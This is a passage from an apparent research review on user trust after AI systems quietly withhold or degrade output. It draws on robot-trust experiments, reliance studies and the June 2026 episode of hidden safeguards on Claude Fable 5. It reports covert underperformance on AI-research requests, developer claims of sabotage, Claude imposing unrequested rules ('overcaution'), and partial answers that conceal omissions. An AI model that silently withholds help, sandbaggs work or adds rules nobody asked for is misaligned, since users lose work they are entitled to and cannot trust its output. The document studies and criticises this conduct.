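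In each round, players decide whether to accept the robot's results before they learn what the robot collected. The game is closer to the lawyer's situation than most robot experiments are, because players rely on the work before they discover the problem.

*Evaluation of Performance-Trust vs Moral-Trust Violation in 3D Environment* (Trivedi, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette, 2022) reports preliminary results from a game played by about 100 people and describes plans for a more realistic version. People reacted differently to the performance failure and the moral failure, and the moral failure had a significant effect on trust. The paper gives no ratings, so the size of the difference is unclear.

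*A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025) reports an online experiment with a similar result. Moral violations did more damage to participants' moral trust in a robot and to their willingness to work with it again. The effect on willingness is more informative, because a moral failure would almost certainly lower moral trust.

Kox and colleagues show most clearly how learning the cause affects trust. Each of their 44 student participants carried out two simulated military missions, following a robot or human partner that was supposed to detect explosives. In both missions, an explosive went off a few metres ahead. The partner later explained either that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive, or that it had chosen the quickest route, despite the danger, because they were losing time. Each participant heard one explanation per mission. Average ratings of the partner,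 on a scale from 1 to 5, were as follows:

| Explanation | Quality rated | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

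Before the explanation, the ratings in the two missions were almost the same. Afterwards, ratings of benevolence and integrity nearly returned to their original levels for the partner who had made an error. For the partner who had made a choice, the benevolence rating fell further and the integrity rating did not recover significantly. Whether the partner was a robot or a human made no detectable difference, although each group had only 22 people.

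Some of the gap may come from the wording. The error explanation included "I failed to advise you correctly," which is close to an apology, while the choice explanation contained no admission of fault. The gap also didn't clearly extend to behaviour. Participants' willingness to take the partner on another mission averaged 3.0 after the error and 2.5 after the choice, a difference that was not significant in this small sample.

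The partner's choice was also much milder than hidden withholding, because it served the shared mission and the partner admitted it without being caught. That openness may be why perceived integrity didn't fall further. In Eiser and White's study of nuclear plant managers, people reacted far worse to a danger the managers had missed and covered up than to one they admitted ignoring. If the lawyer discovered the provider's instruction by accident, perceived integrity would probably fall along with perceived benevolence.

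*Human Perceptions of Social Robot Deception Behaviors* (Rosero and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 498 people each judged a story about a robot that deceived someone. In one story, a care robot told a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her late husband would be home soon. In another, a robot pretended to feel pain. In the third, a cleaning robot hid the fact that it was filming. People considered the hidden filming the most deceptive and disapproved of it most, while the lie to the patient got the most approval. Hiding a capability therefore seems to bother people more than a well-meant falsehood does. But secret filming also invades privacy, which leaving clauses off a list does not, and that could account for much of the disapproval.

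*Affective Responses to Trust Violations in a Human-Autonomy Teaming Context* found that ability violations had stronger effects on negative feelings than integrity violations did. Feelings aren't the same as trust, and incompetence may just be more annoying at the time, but the finding is a reason not to assume that users always react more strongly to dishonesty.

### What users suspect and whom they blame

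Users can react to deliberate withholding only if they suspect it. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 regular users of language models, aged 18 to 29, about 11 kinds of manipulation, including flattery and undisclosed favouritism towards a brand. For each kind, participants compared a manipulative answer with a neutral one. They readily noticed apparent bias or a commercial agenda, but they often missed subtler tactics or accepted them as ordinary chatbot behaviour, especially when focused on a task or doubting their own judgement.

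Quiet omission was not among the 11 kinds, but it would probably be harder to recognise than any of them. Flattery is visible in the answer, and participants had a neutral answer beside it for comparison. Someone who discovers that a clause is missing has neither advantage, and may well attribute the gap to how language models work. The provider would then lose only as much trust as it would for a lapse of ability, even if it had ordered the omission.

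Users could also make the opposite mistake. IMPO's *When Expressive Humanoid Robots Are Awkward, People Become Wary, Study Says* reports that people tend to treat an expressive robot's mistake as a social violation, while a motionless robot's mistake looks mechanical. If the same is true of text, users might read bad faith into a warm, chatty assistant's innocent omission.

Even users who suspect intent disagree about whose it was. Participants in the study by Shi and colleagues held companies and developers, the model itself, or users responsible, and often described responsibility as shared or unclear. Those in the study by Rosero and colleagues tended to blame a robot's developers or owners, particularly for hidden filming. Some students in the explosives experiment treated the robot as separate from its sensors. One put the fault in the sensors, remarking that the robot "bases its decisions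 on what its sensors detect."

Where users place the blame affects what they do next. A lawyer who blames the model can switch to another model from the same provider, but switching models makes no sense if the provider ordered the omission. A lawyer who feels guilty about not rereading the contract may hardly change their view of the assistant.

The reason a system gives for refusing can also shift the blame. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, distinguish three kinds of reason. Claiming inability places responsibility on the model, citing policy places it on an outside authority such as the provider, and objecting on moral grounds places it on the person who asked. When they sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models, most of the models gave ethical reasons for refusing.

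The stated reason need not be the true one. In the explosives experiment, participants forgave an error more readily than a choice, so a provider has an incentive to describe withholding as a technical limit. If users find out, they will have a lie to add to the original omission. Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019), in *I Don't Believe You*, tested combinations of failure and response with 82 people and a robot. Participants were significantly more likely to retaliate against the robot when it presented its failure as one of integrity and then denied responsibility. (How apologies work for each kind of failure is part of the question of trust repair.)

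### Why a quiet omission can get better ratings than a refusal

Wester and colleagues (2024), as summarized by Li and colleagues, found that people often considered brief denials more frustrating, and less useful, appropriate and relevant, than responses that offered information or pointed them elsewhere.

*Let Them Down Easy!* adds partial answers that don't look like refusals. They sound cooperative and give general information, but they deliberately leave out anything specific enough to act on and never mention a limit. The researchers call the effect "an illusion of compliance." Each of the 480 participants rated eight answers, four to requests with a harmless motive and four to requests with a malicious one. The researchers assigned the motives. The table shows how far ratings fell below those of a full answer, on a scale from 1 to 7.

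| Response | Satisfaction | Transparency | Willingness to use the chatbot again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | −3.45 | −2.63 | −2.98 |
| Refusal with a reason | −2.68 | −1.10 | −2.19 |
| Refusal with an alternative | −2.74 | −1.77 | −2.25 |
| Partial answer, no notice | −1.41 | −0.94 | −1.21 |

The most striking results are the ratings of how transparent the chatbot seemed in deciding what to disclose. Partial answers written to conceal that decision did at least as well overall as refusals that explained it, though the 0.16-point difference could be due to chance. When the motive was harmless, partial answers scored 0.44 points lower than full answers, while explained refusals scored 0.99 lower. When the motive was malicious, partial answers did worse than explained refusals, scoring 1.44 points below full answers compared with 1.22.

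Participants did sense that partial answers lacked something. They rated how far the chatbot had complied 1.34 points lower for partial answers than for full ones, and 4.18 points lower for bare refusals. But they gave all their ratings immediately, and the researchers didn't show them what a full answer to the same question would have contained. Wester and colleagues compared styles of denial and also didn't test what happens when a user discovers a hidden gap. The ratings therefore describe how users see a quiet omission before they discover it, when it can easily look better than an honest refusal.

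This could mislead a provider that judges its system by users' immediate reactions. It would see satisfaction rise as vague answers replaced refusals, and would learn of the harm only if users later discovered what was missing and reported it. However, nine models from 2025 or earlier rarely gave partial answers, and the reward models that score answers during training often ranked such answers last. In the test by Li and colleagues, which defined partial answers somewhat differently, they made up only 4% of responses to harmful requests, and most refusals were explicit.

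### The argument over withholding without notice

There is a reasonable case for withholding information quietly. A user's reasons for asking are usually unclear, and a general answer doesn't require guessing them. *Let Them Down Easy!* also notes that people give vague answers to be polite. Li and colleagues warn that moralising refusals may leave users in sensitive situations feeling shamed or provoked. An open refusal may also prompt a user to rephrase the request, and it shows someone with bad intentions where the limit is, while a vague answer gives them less information to exploit.

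The main reply is that an open refusal lets the user look elsewhere. One question in the guardrail study was how to prevent network intrusions, and the user with a harmless motive was an IT specialist protecting a company. If the answer omits a common defence and the specialist isn't told, the specialist may believe the network is secure. A refusal would irritate the specialist, who would then consult a manual. The lawyer would also have been better off with no list than with seven clauses presented as complete, because without a list the lawyer would have read the contract.

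Quietly withholding part of an answer may not hold back malicious users for long, because someone who follows incomplete instructions will probably notice when they don't work. A harmless user who only wanted to understand the subject may never find out that anything was missing, so the concealment could last longest for the people it was least meant to affect.

Open refusals can also make other answers more credible. If a system always announces when it is withholding something, users can treat an answer without such a notice as evidence that nothing was withheld, which they cannot do if the system sometimes withholds quietly. However, users may not make this inference. In the earlier study of chatbots that refuse, people considered the chatbots' definite answers no more confident than those of a system that never refused.

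How much these objections matter depends on what is missing. Few harmless users need the last step in making a dangerous chemical, so quietly leaving it out hardly affects them. The objections are much stronger for a list of defences or termination clauses, because users assume the list is complete and act on it.

An AI system can also give the general information and say that it has left something out. The guardrail study didn't test this. Its refusals with an alternative come closest, but they declined the request and offered only related information. Partial answers differed from the refusals both in engaging with the question and in not mentioning a limit, so the ratings can't show which difference people liked. If they mainly liked getting the information, a provider could add a one-sentence notice without lowering satisfaction much.

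## What happened when users learned that deployed AI systems had quietly done less?

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, put Claude Fable 5 on general sale with a limit that withheld some of the model's help without users seeing it. Within about two days the company apologised and promised to make the limit visible. Anthropic described the limit in its own documents, so there is little doubt about what it did, but how users responded is much less clear.

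### What Anthropic hid and what it disclosed

Fable 5 is the public version of a model that Anthropic otherwise gives only to vetted partners. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen requests for certain topics, including cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a classifier flags a request in the app, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the app tells the user.

At launch, Anthropic treated requests aimed at developing frontier language models differently, including requests to build the systems that train them or design AI chips. Fable 5 would keep answering these requests, but less effectively. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, which the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert wrote on the day of the release, quotes the statement that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user" from the system card, the long safety document released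 with the model. Anthropic listed three possible methods: changing the user's prompt, shifting the model's internal activity in a chosen direction (a steering vector), or making a small trained adjustment to its weights. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, describes the original limit as a silent switch to a weaker model, but Anthropic had written that Fable 5 would not fall back to a different one.

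Later reports give different impressions of whether Anthropic had disclosed any of this. Levytam (2026), in *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work*, calls the safeguards "undisclosed", but Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, quoted them from the card on 10 June. The policy was public from the first day in a 319-page document, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that Anthropic left it out of the launch blog post. Anthropic did hide each use of the policy, so nobody would learn that a particular answer had been weakened.

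Anthropic replaced the original passage in its *System Card* (2026) with a description of a visible fallback, according to the card's changelog entry for 11 June. The change may have added to the confusion about whether the limit was ever documented.

People therefore learned about a rule without learning of any gap in the output they had received. Lambert's essay and the news reports from June don't identify any answer that the limit weakened. As with other quiet omissions, users would probably have attributed such an answer to the model's ability. Early prototypes of the safeguards caused repeated reasoning failures, according to the card, though Anthropic doesn't report whether the version it launched had the same problem.

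### How many users had reason to worry

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's estimate that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. This concentration implies that the limit was not negligible for some organisations, even though it affected little traffic overall. If the affected organisations sent an average amount of traffic and accounted for all the affected requests, the limit would have applied to at least 30% of their traffic. If they sent ten times the average amount, the share would have been at least 3%.

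These rates affect how likely it is that the limit caused a user's poor answer. Suppose Fable 5 gives poor answers to 5% of requests for ordinary reasons, and every limited request gets a poor answer. At the overall rate of 0.03%, the limit would account for fewer than 1 in 100 poor answers. It would account for about 38% of them at an organisation with 3% of its requests limited, and about 90% at one with 30% limited.

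A company training its own language models would therefore have had good reason to be suspicious, while a law firm mostly would not. But under this design, neither could find out how often its own requests were affected, and a researcher whose work was close to the boundary could not tell which side a request fell on. The only evidence these users had was an estimate from Anthropic, the company that had chosen not to notify them.

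### The reasons and the objections

Anthropic had to justify both the restriction and the fact that users couldn't see it. The card said the restriction was meant to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without equal safeguards. It added that the terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models. A spokesperson later told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the safeguards also protected the lead of the United States and its allies in advanced chips and the software that runs them.

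After the backlash, Anthropic explained for the first time why the safeguard was invisible, in a statement on X that Willison reproduces. It said that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because users can probe it, so it has to be robust. An invisible one could be narrower, which the company said let it release the model quickly with very few false positives.

A narrow hidden limit may interfere with fewer innocent requests than a broad visible one, which is a real argument for hiding it. The argument is weaker than it looks because competitors already knew from the published policy that the limit existed, so they had a reason to test for it or use another model. Hiding the details kept them from knowing exactly which requests would trigger the limit, but it also kept that information from honest users who needed it.

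Lambert accepted that Anthropic was entitled to its visible restrictions on cybersecurity and biology, even though he expected them to frustrate users. But he complained that the company had misled people about this one, and he asked why it hadn't used a visible classifier here too. He wrote that he could not trust the model in his own field, building models.

Others objected to the restriction itself. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, who argued that Anthropic was reserving its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. He thought this would advance the frontier and increase the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, joked that Fable would become "a bit dumb" when someone working on Alzheimer's disease reached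 the AI part of the project. The LessWrong post on the silent safeguards acknowledges that the target Anthropic had described was narrower than that, but outsiders could not check which work the restriction covered.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. This loss of trust in a company's motives can affect people who have never sent a request about training a language model. It also extends to other laboratories that make safety arguments, much as people in an earlier study lost some trust in doctors in general after one doctor made a mistake.

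Some people who disliked the secrecy still thought the restriction was reasonable. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* calls the hidden version of the restriction a serious mistake but says it is legitimate for Anthropic to want to keep others from developing frontier models with Fable, even if the motive is partly competitive. Ethan Mollick, a prominent user who studies AI at the Wharton business school, wrote about how well the model performed and did not focus on the restrictions.

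### The change to a visible limit

The backlash began within hours of the release. By the next day Anthropic had told reporters that it would make the safeguards visible, and it apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It would now send requests flagged by a classifier to Opus 4.8 and notify the user each time. On the API, which developers use to connect their own software to the model, a flagged request would return a reason for the refusal.

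The change came so quickly that a visible version was evidently possible, which answers part of Lambert's question. But the spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers, so some requests that would have passed unnoticed under the hidden limit may have been refused under the visible one.

The change satisfied the critics only in part. In a note of 11 June, Lambert credited Anthropic with a quick response and wrote that it addressed a key concern, but not fully the trust that had been broken. Willison welcomed the end of the invisible limit but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals. A notice answers the complaint about being misled, and does nothing for someone who wanted help with the work. (Experiments on apologies, which come later, can separate the effect of the apology from that of the change.)

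A July study seemed at first to show that Fable 5's fallback to Opus 4.8 wasn't working as Anthropic had described at launch. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) put thousands of medical questions to Fable 5, which refused 1,945 of them. If Opus 4.8 had taken over, the API should have reported that model's name, but it reported Fable 5 every time. The researchers concluded that the refusals did not fit the described fallback.

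The refusals fit the revised system card. Anthropic's apps automatically fall back to another model by default, but the API that the researchers used blocks the request and returns a reason unless the developer opts in to fallback. The missing fallback is therefore not evidence of a hidden limit. The refusals were not omissions either, because the API labeled them as refusals.

The study does show how much an open safeguard can block. Fable 5 refused 17% of medical licensing questions and 99% of questions in a test of diagnosing rare diseases, while two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 refused almost none in either set. Okonkwo and colleagues could not establish which safeguard was responsible, and some of the refused questions were ordinary material for medical students. On the licensing questions, Fable 5's accuracy was 80% with refusals counted as errors and 97% on the questions it answered.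 Someone who looked only at the first number would conclude that the model knew less medicine than its predecessors, when most of its lost accuracy came from refusals.

Software that sits between a model and its user can also hide the model's open refusals. Suppose a hospital's software sends 100 patient records to a model's API, receives 17 refusals and compiles a report from the other 83 without mentioning the refusals. The model's provider has been open with the hospital's developer, but the doctor reading the report can't tell that any records are missing. When the doctor finds out, they may well blame the model.

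### Accusations in November

Five months later, some developers accused Claude of sabotaging their work. MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026) traces the dispute to a 24 November post in which the developer Pietro Schirano claimed that Claude models undermine research at every stage. Three days later, a developer who posts as Astropulse compared two image models he had trained on his own work, one built with Claude that had gone through 24,000 training steps and one built with Google's Gemini Neon that had gone through only 4,000. He then had Gemini Neon audit his other projects, and reported that removing Claude's changes made one stage of the software 1.6 times faster.

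MadRobot's report and Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) both rely on a post on X by Edwin Arbus of Anthropic. Arbus admitted that the company had secretly limited some AI research on Fable 5 for two days in June. The revised system card and the June statement confirm this. He also denied that Anthropic had trained Claude to sabotage work, but the only support for this denial is the company's word.

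According to Infobae, Arbus attributed some of the new complaints to "overcaution". During a long task, Claude may set itself extra rules and keep following them after they stop being useful. Anthropic had noticed this in Fable 5, the later Opus 5.5 and its own internal work. As a temporary remedy, it advised users to ask Claude to review its rules and drop the unnecessary ones. Overcaution is a plausible explanation, and it would make the fault one of ability. The result would also be close to an omission if Claude left out part of a job because of a restriction the user had never requested or seen.

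The developers' evidence is inconclusive. Astropulse's comparison involved one person's projects, and a second attempt at training an image model may go better because the developer has learned from the first. An audit by a rival company's model can find slow code, but slow code has many innocent causes. Training an image model on one artist's work also differs greatly from the frontier language-model development that the June limit targeted. In a convincing test, Claude would do the same coding tasks many times, sometimes presented as AI research and sometimes not, and graders who didn't know which was which would compare the results.

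After learning of the hidden limit in June, users had reason to suspect others, even if overcaution is the real cause of the poor code. Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% leaves out this effect, because that suspicion extends to users the June limit never affected.

### A lower default in Claude Code

A less deliberate reduction had already caused trouble that spring, when Anthropic lowered the default effort setting in Claude Code, its tool for programmers. At lower effort, the model does less work before it answers, which can save time and computing but may lead it to check fewer files or stop sooner. Goldman reports that the company faced a wave of complaints after quietly rolling out changes that developers said made the tool perform worse. One user analysed thousands of sessions for signs of decline, and Anthropic gave its own account of the changes.

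This is an example of silent degradation, in which a provider lowers the quality of a system's output without telling users at the time. Unlike the June limit, a default applies to everybody who hasn't changed it, whatever they are working on, and a user who knows about it can choose a higher setting. Most of the harm therefore comes from users not knowing about the change, because programmers who thought they were getting the same tool as before had no reason to change the setting or check its work more carefully.

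Users can compare logs from before and after a given date to show that a tool behaved differently, which is stronger evidence than an impression that it has "got worse". But one user's logs can't show how common the decline was, and that user's projects may have become harder in the meantime. Logs also don't show why the provider made a change. The provider knows which settings it altered and when, but it has an interest in presenting its motives favourably.

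Anthropic did lower the default. Some suspect that it meant to give customers less than they had paid for, but neither a session log nor a change in a default can prove that. This case falls somewhere between an error and a choice, in the terms of the experiments on robots that chose a risky route, because Anthropic chose the setting but may not have wanted worse answers.

### What incidents leave unmeasured

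Public incidents are good evidence of what people object to. In June, several critics distinguished between open and hidden restrictions. Lambert was willing to tolerate an open one, which illustrates the difference between ability and integrity more clearly than a rating scale could. But the people who spoke up were mostly researchers, developers and policy experts with large audiences. They read a long technical document on the day it appeared, and many had a professional stake in the restriction. Compared with them, a lawyer who learns that an AI system's output left out two clauses might care much less about the company's motives and much more about the client.

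The episode also shows that a provider can respond within a day or two when the complaint is public and the fix is available. This is probably close to the fastest case, because Anthropic had already built visible fallbacks for other topics and had written down the policy that people were complaining about. A response will usually take longer when users first have to prove that anything has changed, as with Claude Code, and the record doesn't include reductions that nobody notices.

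Much less is known about what people did next. According to MadRobot, Schirano built an add-on called "DoNotSabotage" that passes Claude's work to a competitor's model, and Astropulse said he would stop using Anthropic's models until the company had provably resolved the problem. These reports describe changed reliance as well as lower trust, but they come from two people at the centre of a public argument. Users who complained but carried on as before had little reason to say so publicly.

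Anthropic's reported revenue rose that summer, but a company total can't show whether users minded. If the affected organisations made up 0.1% of customers, spent ten times the average and all left at once, revenue would fall by about 1%, which a fast-growing company could regain within days. Revenue could also rise while customers checked the model's work more carefully or stopped giving it their most sensitive tasks.

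Anthropic could answer the question from its own usage records by comparing organisations that had sent many requests of the restricted kind with similar ones that had not, before and after 9 June. The best measure would be their use of Claude for unrelated work, such as ordinary web programming, because a fall there would be a sign that the loss of trust had spread. A fall in restricted requests would prove little, since the visible limit blocks them and even customers who trusted Anthropic completely would have to take them elsewhere.

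### Trust and use in developer surveys

Surveys cover far more people and suggest that falling trust doesn't always reduce use. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, asks about trust and use every year. In its *2025 Developer Survey*, 84% of respondents used AI tools in their work or planned to, up from 76% in 2024. Over the same year, the share who trusted the accuracy of AI output fell from 43% to 33%, while the share who distrusted it rose from 31% to 46%.

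Programmers' use of AI tools rose while their trust in them fell. Wider use may have taught people where the tools fail, in which case lower trust might be better calibrated. Employers and colleagues may also expect programmers to use AI whatever they think of it. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because it samples different people each year and doesn't track how one person changes after a bad experience. It also predates the incidents of 2026.

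"Use" is also a loose measure of reliance. Programmers who accept every suggestion, programmers who rewrite most of them, and people who only plan to start all count as users. Those who rewrite most suggestions may have responded appropriately to earlier failures by keeping the tool and checking its work, but a survey that measures only whether people use AI would show no change.

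## Do users afterwards rely on the system better, or only less?

After finding the two missing termination clauses, the lawyer could stop using the assistant, recheck everything it produces, or keep accepting the clauses it lists and search the rest of the contract for others. The third response fits the failure best, because the seven clauses the assistant listed were all real, but it missed two. A trust rating can't distinguish between these responses, since trust may have fallen equally before any of them. Whether people rely on a system better after a failure depends on whether they now doubt the parts of its work that are unreliable.

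### Trusting silence and trusting alarms

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) gave separate names to two ways people respond to a warning system. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler) defines compliance as the tendency to act when the system gives an alert, and reliance as the tendency not to act while it gives none. Because "reliance" can also mean using a system's output at all, "trusting alarms" and "trusting silence" are clearer terms.

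How much people should trust a system's alarms or its silence depends on the share of each that is correct. For the lawyer, each clause on the list works like an alarm, and each omitted clause like a silence. If the contract has 500 clauses, all seven alarms were correct, and so were 491 of the 493 silences, or 99.6%. A clause's absence from the list is therefore still good evidence that it isn't a termination clause. But a lawyer who needs every termination clause depends on all 493 silences being correct, and two were wrong.

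The looser setting described earlier lists 34 clauses. Only nine of them (26%) are real, but they are all the real ones in the contract, so a lawyer using this list should check every item on it and ignore the rest of the contract. A lawyer using the strict list should instead accept the listed items and search the rest.

An omission is a miss, so discovering one should reduce users' trust in a system's silence but not in its alarms. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006; journal article 2007). They had 32 students do a tracking task while an automated aid helped them monitor a simulated system for failures. Some students had an aid prone to misses, and others had one prone to false alarms. Misses reduced only the students' trust in silence, as they should. False alarms reduced their trust in both alarms and silence, and harmed their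 overall performance more than misses did.

Selective distrust still takes attention away from other work. In simulated flights of unmanned aircraft, pilots did worse on their other tasks when an unreliable aid missed problems, probably because they no longer trusted the aid to alert them and spent more time watching the gauges. Similarly, a lawyer who searches each contract again after the assistant has finished has less time for other work, even if the distrust is appropriate.

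People don't always separate the two kinds of trust completely. In another experiment, with aids that were between 55% and 100% reliable, misses greatly reduced trust in silence but also slightly reduced trust in alarms. The separation may be weaker still with language models. The students received alarms one at a time and could check the aid's silence against the gauges, whereas the lawyer receives a single document and may judge it as a whole. The lawyer might then respond to the two missing clauses by rechecking the page numbers of the other seven, which were already correct.

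Researchers could measure whether users' distrust is selective by recording what they open after they discover an omission. The distrust is selective if they go back to the source to look for more missing items, rather than mostly rechecking items that the system included.

### Spread from one component to another

Many systems combine several functions, and a failure in one may lower trust in the others. Keller and Rice (2010), in *System-Wide versus Component-Specific Trust Using Multiple Aids*, tested this with a simulated flight task in which participants tracked a target while monitoring several gauges, each with its own automated aid. Participants treated a perfect aid much as they treated the unreliable ones beside it, rather than judging each aid by its own record. The title of a later study of simulated aviation, *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects* (2013),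 calls this spread contagion.

The participants' behaviour may exaggerate how much their distrust had spread. Someone who has to look at one gauge because its aid is unreliable can glance at the next one with almost no extra effort, even while believing that its aid works perfectly. Checking a second function of an AI assistant usually takes much more effort. A lawyer who doubts the assistant's lists of termination clauses would need a separate reading to check its summary of the payment terms, so the lawyer's behaviour would better indicate whether distrust had spread.

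Users also have more trouble separating an assistant's functions, because the gauges were separate instruments, while an assistant answers every request in the same window under the same name. How far distrust should spread from one function to the others depends on how plausible it is that a fault affects all of them, as in the earlier calculation with clustered omissions.

### When a person and an AI share the work

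People seem to separate their judgements more easily when a person and an AI system have clearly different roles. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, had 157 people play a student choosing courses with an academic advisor. For some participants, the student picked an invalid course and the advisor didn't notice at first. This is close to an omission, because a student could expect an advisor to point out the problem. The advisor then either found the mistake using a rule book, asked an AI assistant to check the schedule, or received an automatic warning from the assistant. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule.

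The advisor's failure lowered every measure of trust in the advisor. With no AI involved, participants rated the advisor's trustworthiness at 85 out of 100 when the advisor made no error and 64 when the advisor made one. Their ratings of the AI assistant didn't change significantly, even though it had caught the mistake.

| How the advisor's work was checked | No error | Error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
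| Rule book, no AI | 6.4 | 4.4 | −2.0 |
| AI, when the advisor asked | 6.1 | 4.9 | −1.2 |
| AI, automatically | 5.9 | 5.3 | −0.6 |

The advisor appears to lose less when an AI system is monitoring, but the experiment found no significant difference between the three arrangements. With roughly 26 people per group, it was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

In a follow-up experiment on a medical task, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) showed 166 people a technician performing an ultrasound scan for blood clots in the leg. In the version with errors, the technician twice lost sight of the vein or produced a poor image, then corrected the problem with help from a reference book or an AI system. Across both experiments, an expert's errors lowered all eight ratings of the expert but did not significantly change ratings of the AI system.

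These results suggest that people blame whoever visibly failed. But a significant effect on the expert and a non-significant one on the AI system don't prove that the effects differ, and the researchers say they did not test the difference directly. The AI system was also always correct, so participants had no reason to trust it less. More surprisingly, it gained no trust from catching the errors. Participants may have seen its warnings as a routine procedure that required no judgement.

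Neither experiment tested the lawyer's situation, in which the AI system fails and a person passes on the result. The client deals only with the lawyer and may never learn that an assistant compiled the list. If people blame whoever they see fail, the client will lose trust in the lawyer, and only the lawyer can lose trust in the assistant.

The medical experiment also suggests that visible checking can affect a professional's reputation. Participants rated the technician's expertise at 5.7 out of 7 when the AI system monitored the scan automatically, 5.0 when the technician asked it for help, and 4.6 when there was no AI. Asking for help didn't significantly lower the rating compared with using the reference book, but some participants said it looked like uncertainty or inexperience, while others saw it as careful. The advising experiment showed no such differences, so the effect may depend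 on the profession.

### Choosing a worse alternative

Even well-founded distrust can lead to worse decisions if people turn to something less reliable. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies in which participants saw forecasts by an algorithm, a human, both or neither, on tasks such as predicting how well business students would do. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the algorithm's future forecasts or the human's.

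The algorithm was the better forecaster, but participants who had seen it perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. The researchers concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake.

The participants had reason to lose confidence in the algorithm, because it did make errors, but they were mistaken to choose a forecaster who made larger ones. Similarly, when the lawyer learns that an assistant misses some clauses, they also need to know how many they would miss without it before deciding whether to keep using it.

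Suppose the assistant finds 88% of termination clauses, about the middle of the range for the models in the contract study, and a lawyer reading alone finds 80%. In a contract with nine such clauses, the assistant misses about 1.1 on average and the lawyer misses 1.8. A lawyer who stops using the assistant because it missed two clauses would miss nearly as many in each contract, probably without knowing it. If the lawyer reads the contract and also uses the assistant, and they miss clauses independently, together they miss 2.4%, or about 0.2 clauses per contract. The real figure would be higher because clauses buried in a payment schedule are hard for both to find, but the two together would still miss fewer than either alone.

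This requires the lawyer to do the reading that the assistant was supposed to save. For a routine contract, it may be better to use the assistant alone and accept that it sometimes misses a clause. The lawyer would then rely on it as much as before but would no longer tell the client that the list is complete.

### What one bad outcome does to the next decision

Seeing a system's results doesn't always discourage people from using it. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which a total of 1,511 people predicted whether couples who had met through speed dating would go on a second date. Participants first gave a probability for each couple on their own, then saw the prediction of an AI model that was about 79% accurate and could revise their answer. After each revision, about half of them learned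 what had really happened.

The researchers measured how far participants moved towards the AI's prediction with

weight of advice = (first answer − final answer) / (first answer − AI's answer).

A value of 0 means the participant ignored the AI, and 1 means the participant adopted its prediction. A negative value means the participant moved away from the prediction, and a value above 1 means the participant went past it.

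Participants who learned the outcomes gave the AI more weight, by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. This seems to contradict the results on algorithm aversion, possibly because the tasks reveal errors at different rates. A numerical forecast of a student's rank is nearly always off, so nearly every result reveals an error, whereas a prediction about a second date usually points to the right outcome, so most results look like successes. Omissions look more like the dating task, because most lists appear complete and only a few turn out not to be. The results may also differ because participants in the dating task could adjust how much weight they gave the AI, while those choosing a forecaster had to accept or reject it entirely.

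The extra reliance did little to improve accuracy. Learning the outcomes clearly reduced participants' errors in the first experiment but not in the second. Learning them also made participants' behaviour more extreme. The share of answers that went past the AI's prediction rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from it from 3% to 7%.

Ahn and colleagues then examined what happened after participants had followed the AI and ended up further from the truth. Those who received feedback gave the AI less weight when judging the next couple and made larger errors there. Those without feedback, who couldn't know the AI had misled them, gave it no less weight afterwards.

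That drop in trust was probably too large for the evidence. If a person believes the AI is right 79% of the time, as firmly as if they had already seen 20 of its predictions, one failure should lower their estimate to about 75%. Such a small change gives them little reason to ignore the AI's next couple of predictions.

However, the researchers describe this analysis as exploratory. Lost trust may not explain all of the later errors, because errors also tended to increase among participants without feedback, by a little under a third as much, although this increase could be due to chance (*p* = 0.053). The statistical model treats being helped and being harmed by the AI as opposite ends of one scale, so it can show that people respond to their last result, but not that they respond more strongly to a bad one.

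### Evidence that stops arriving

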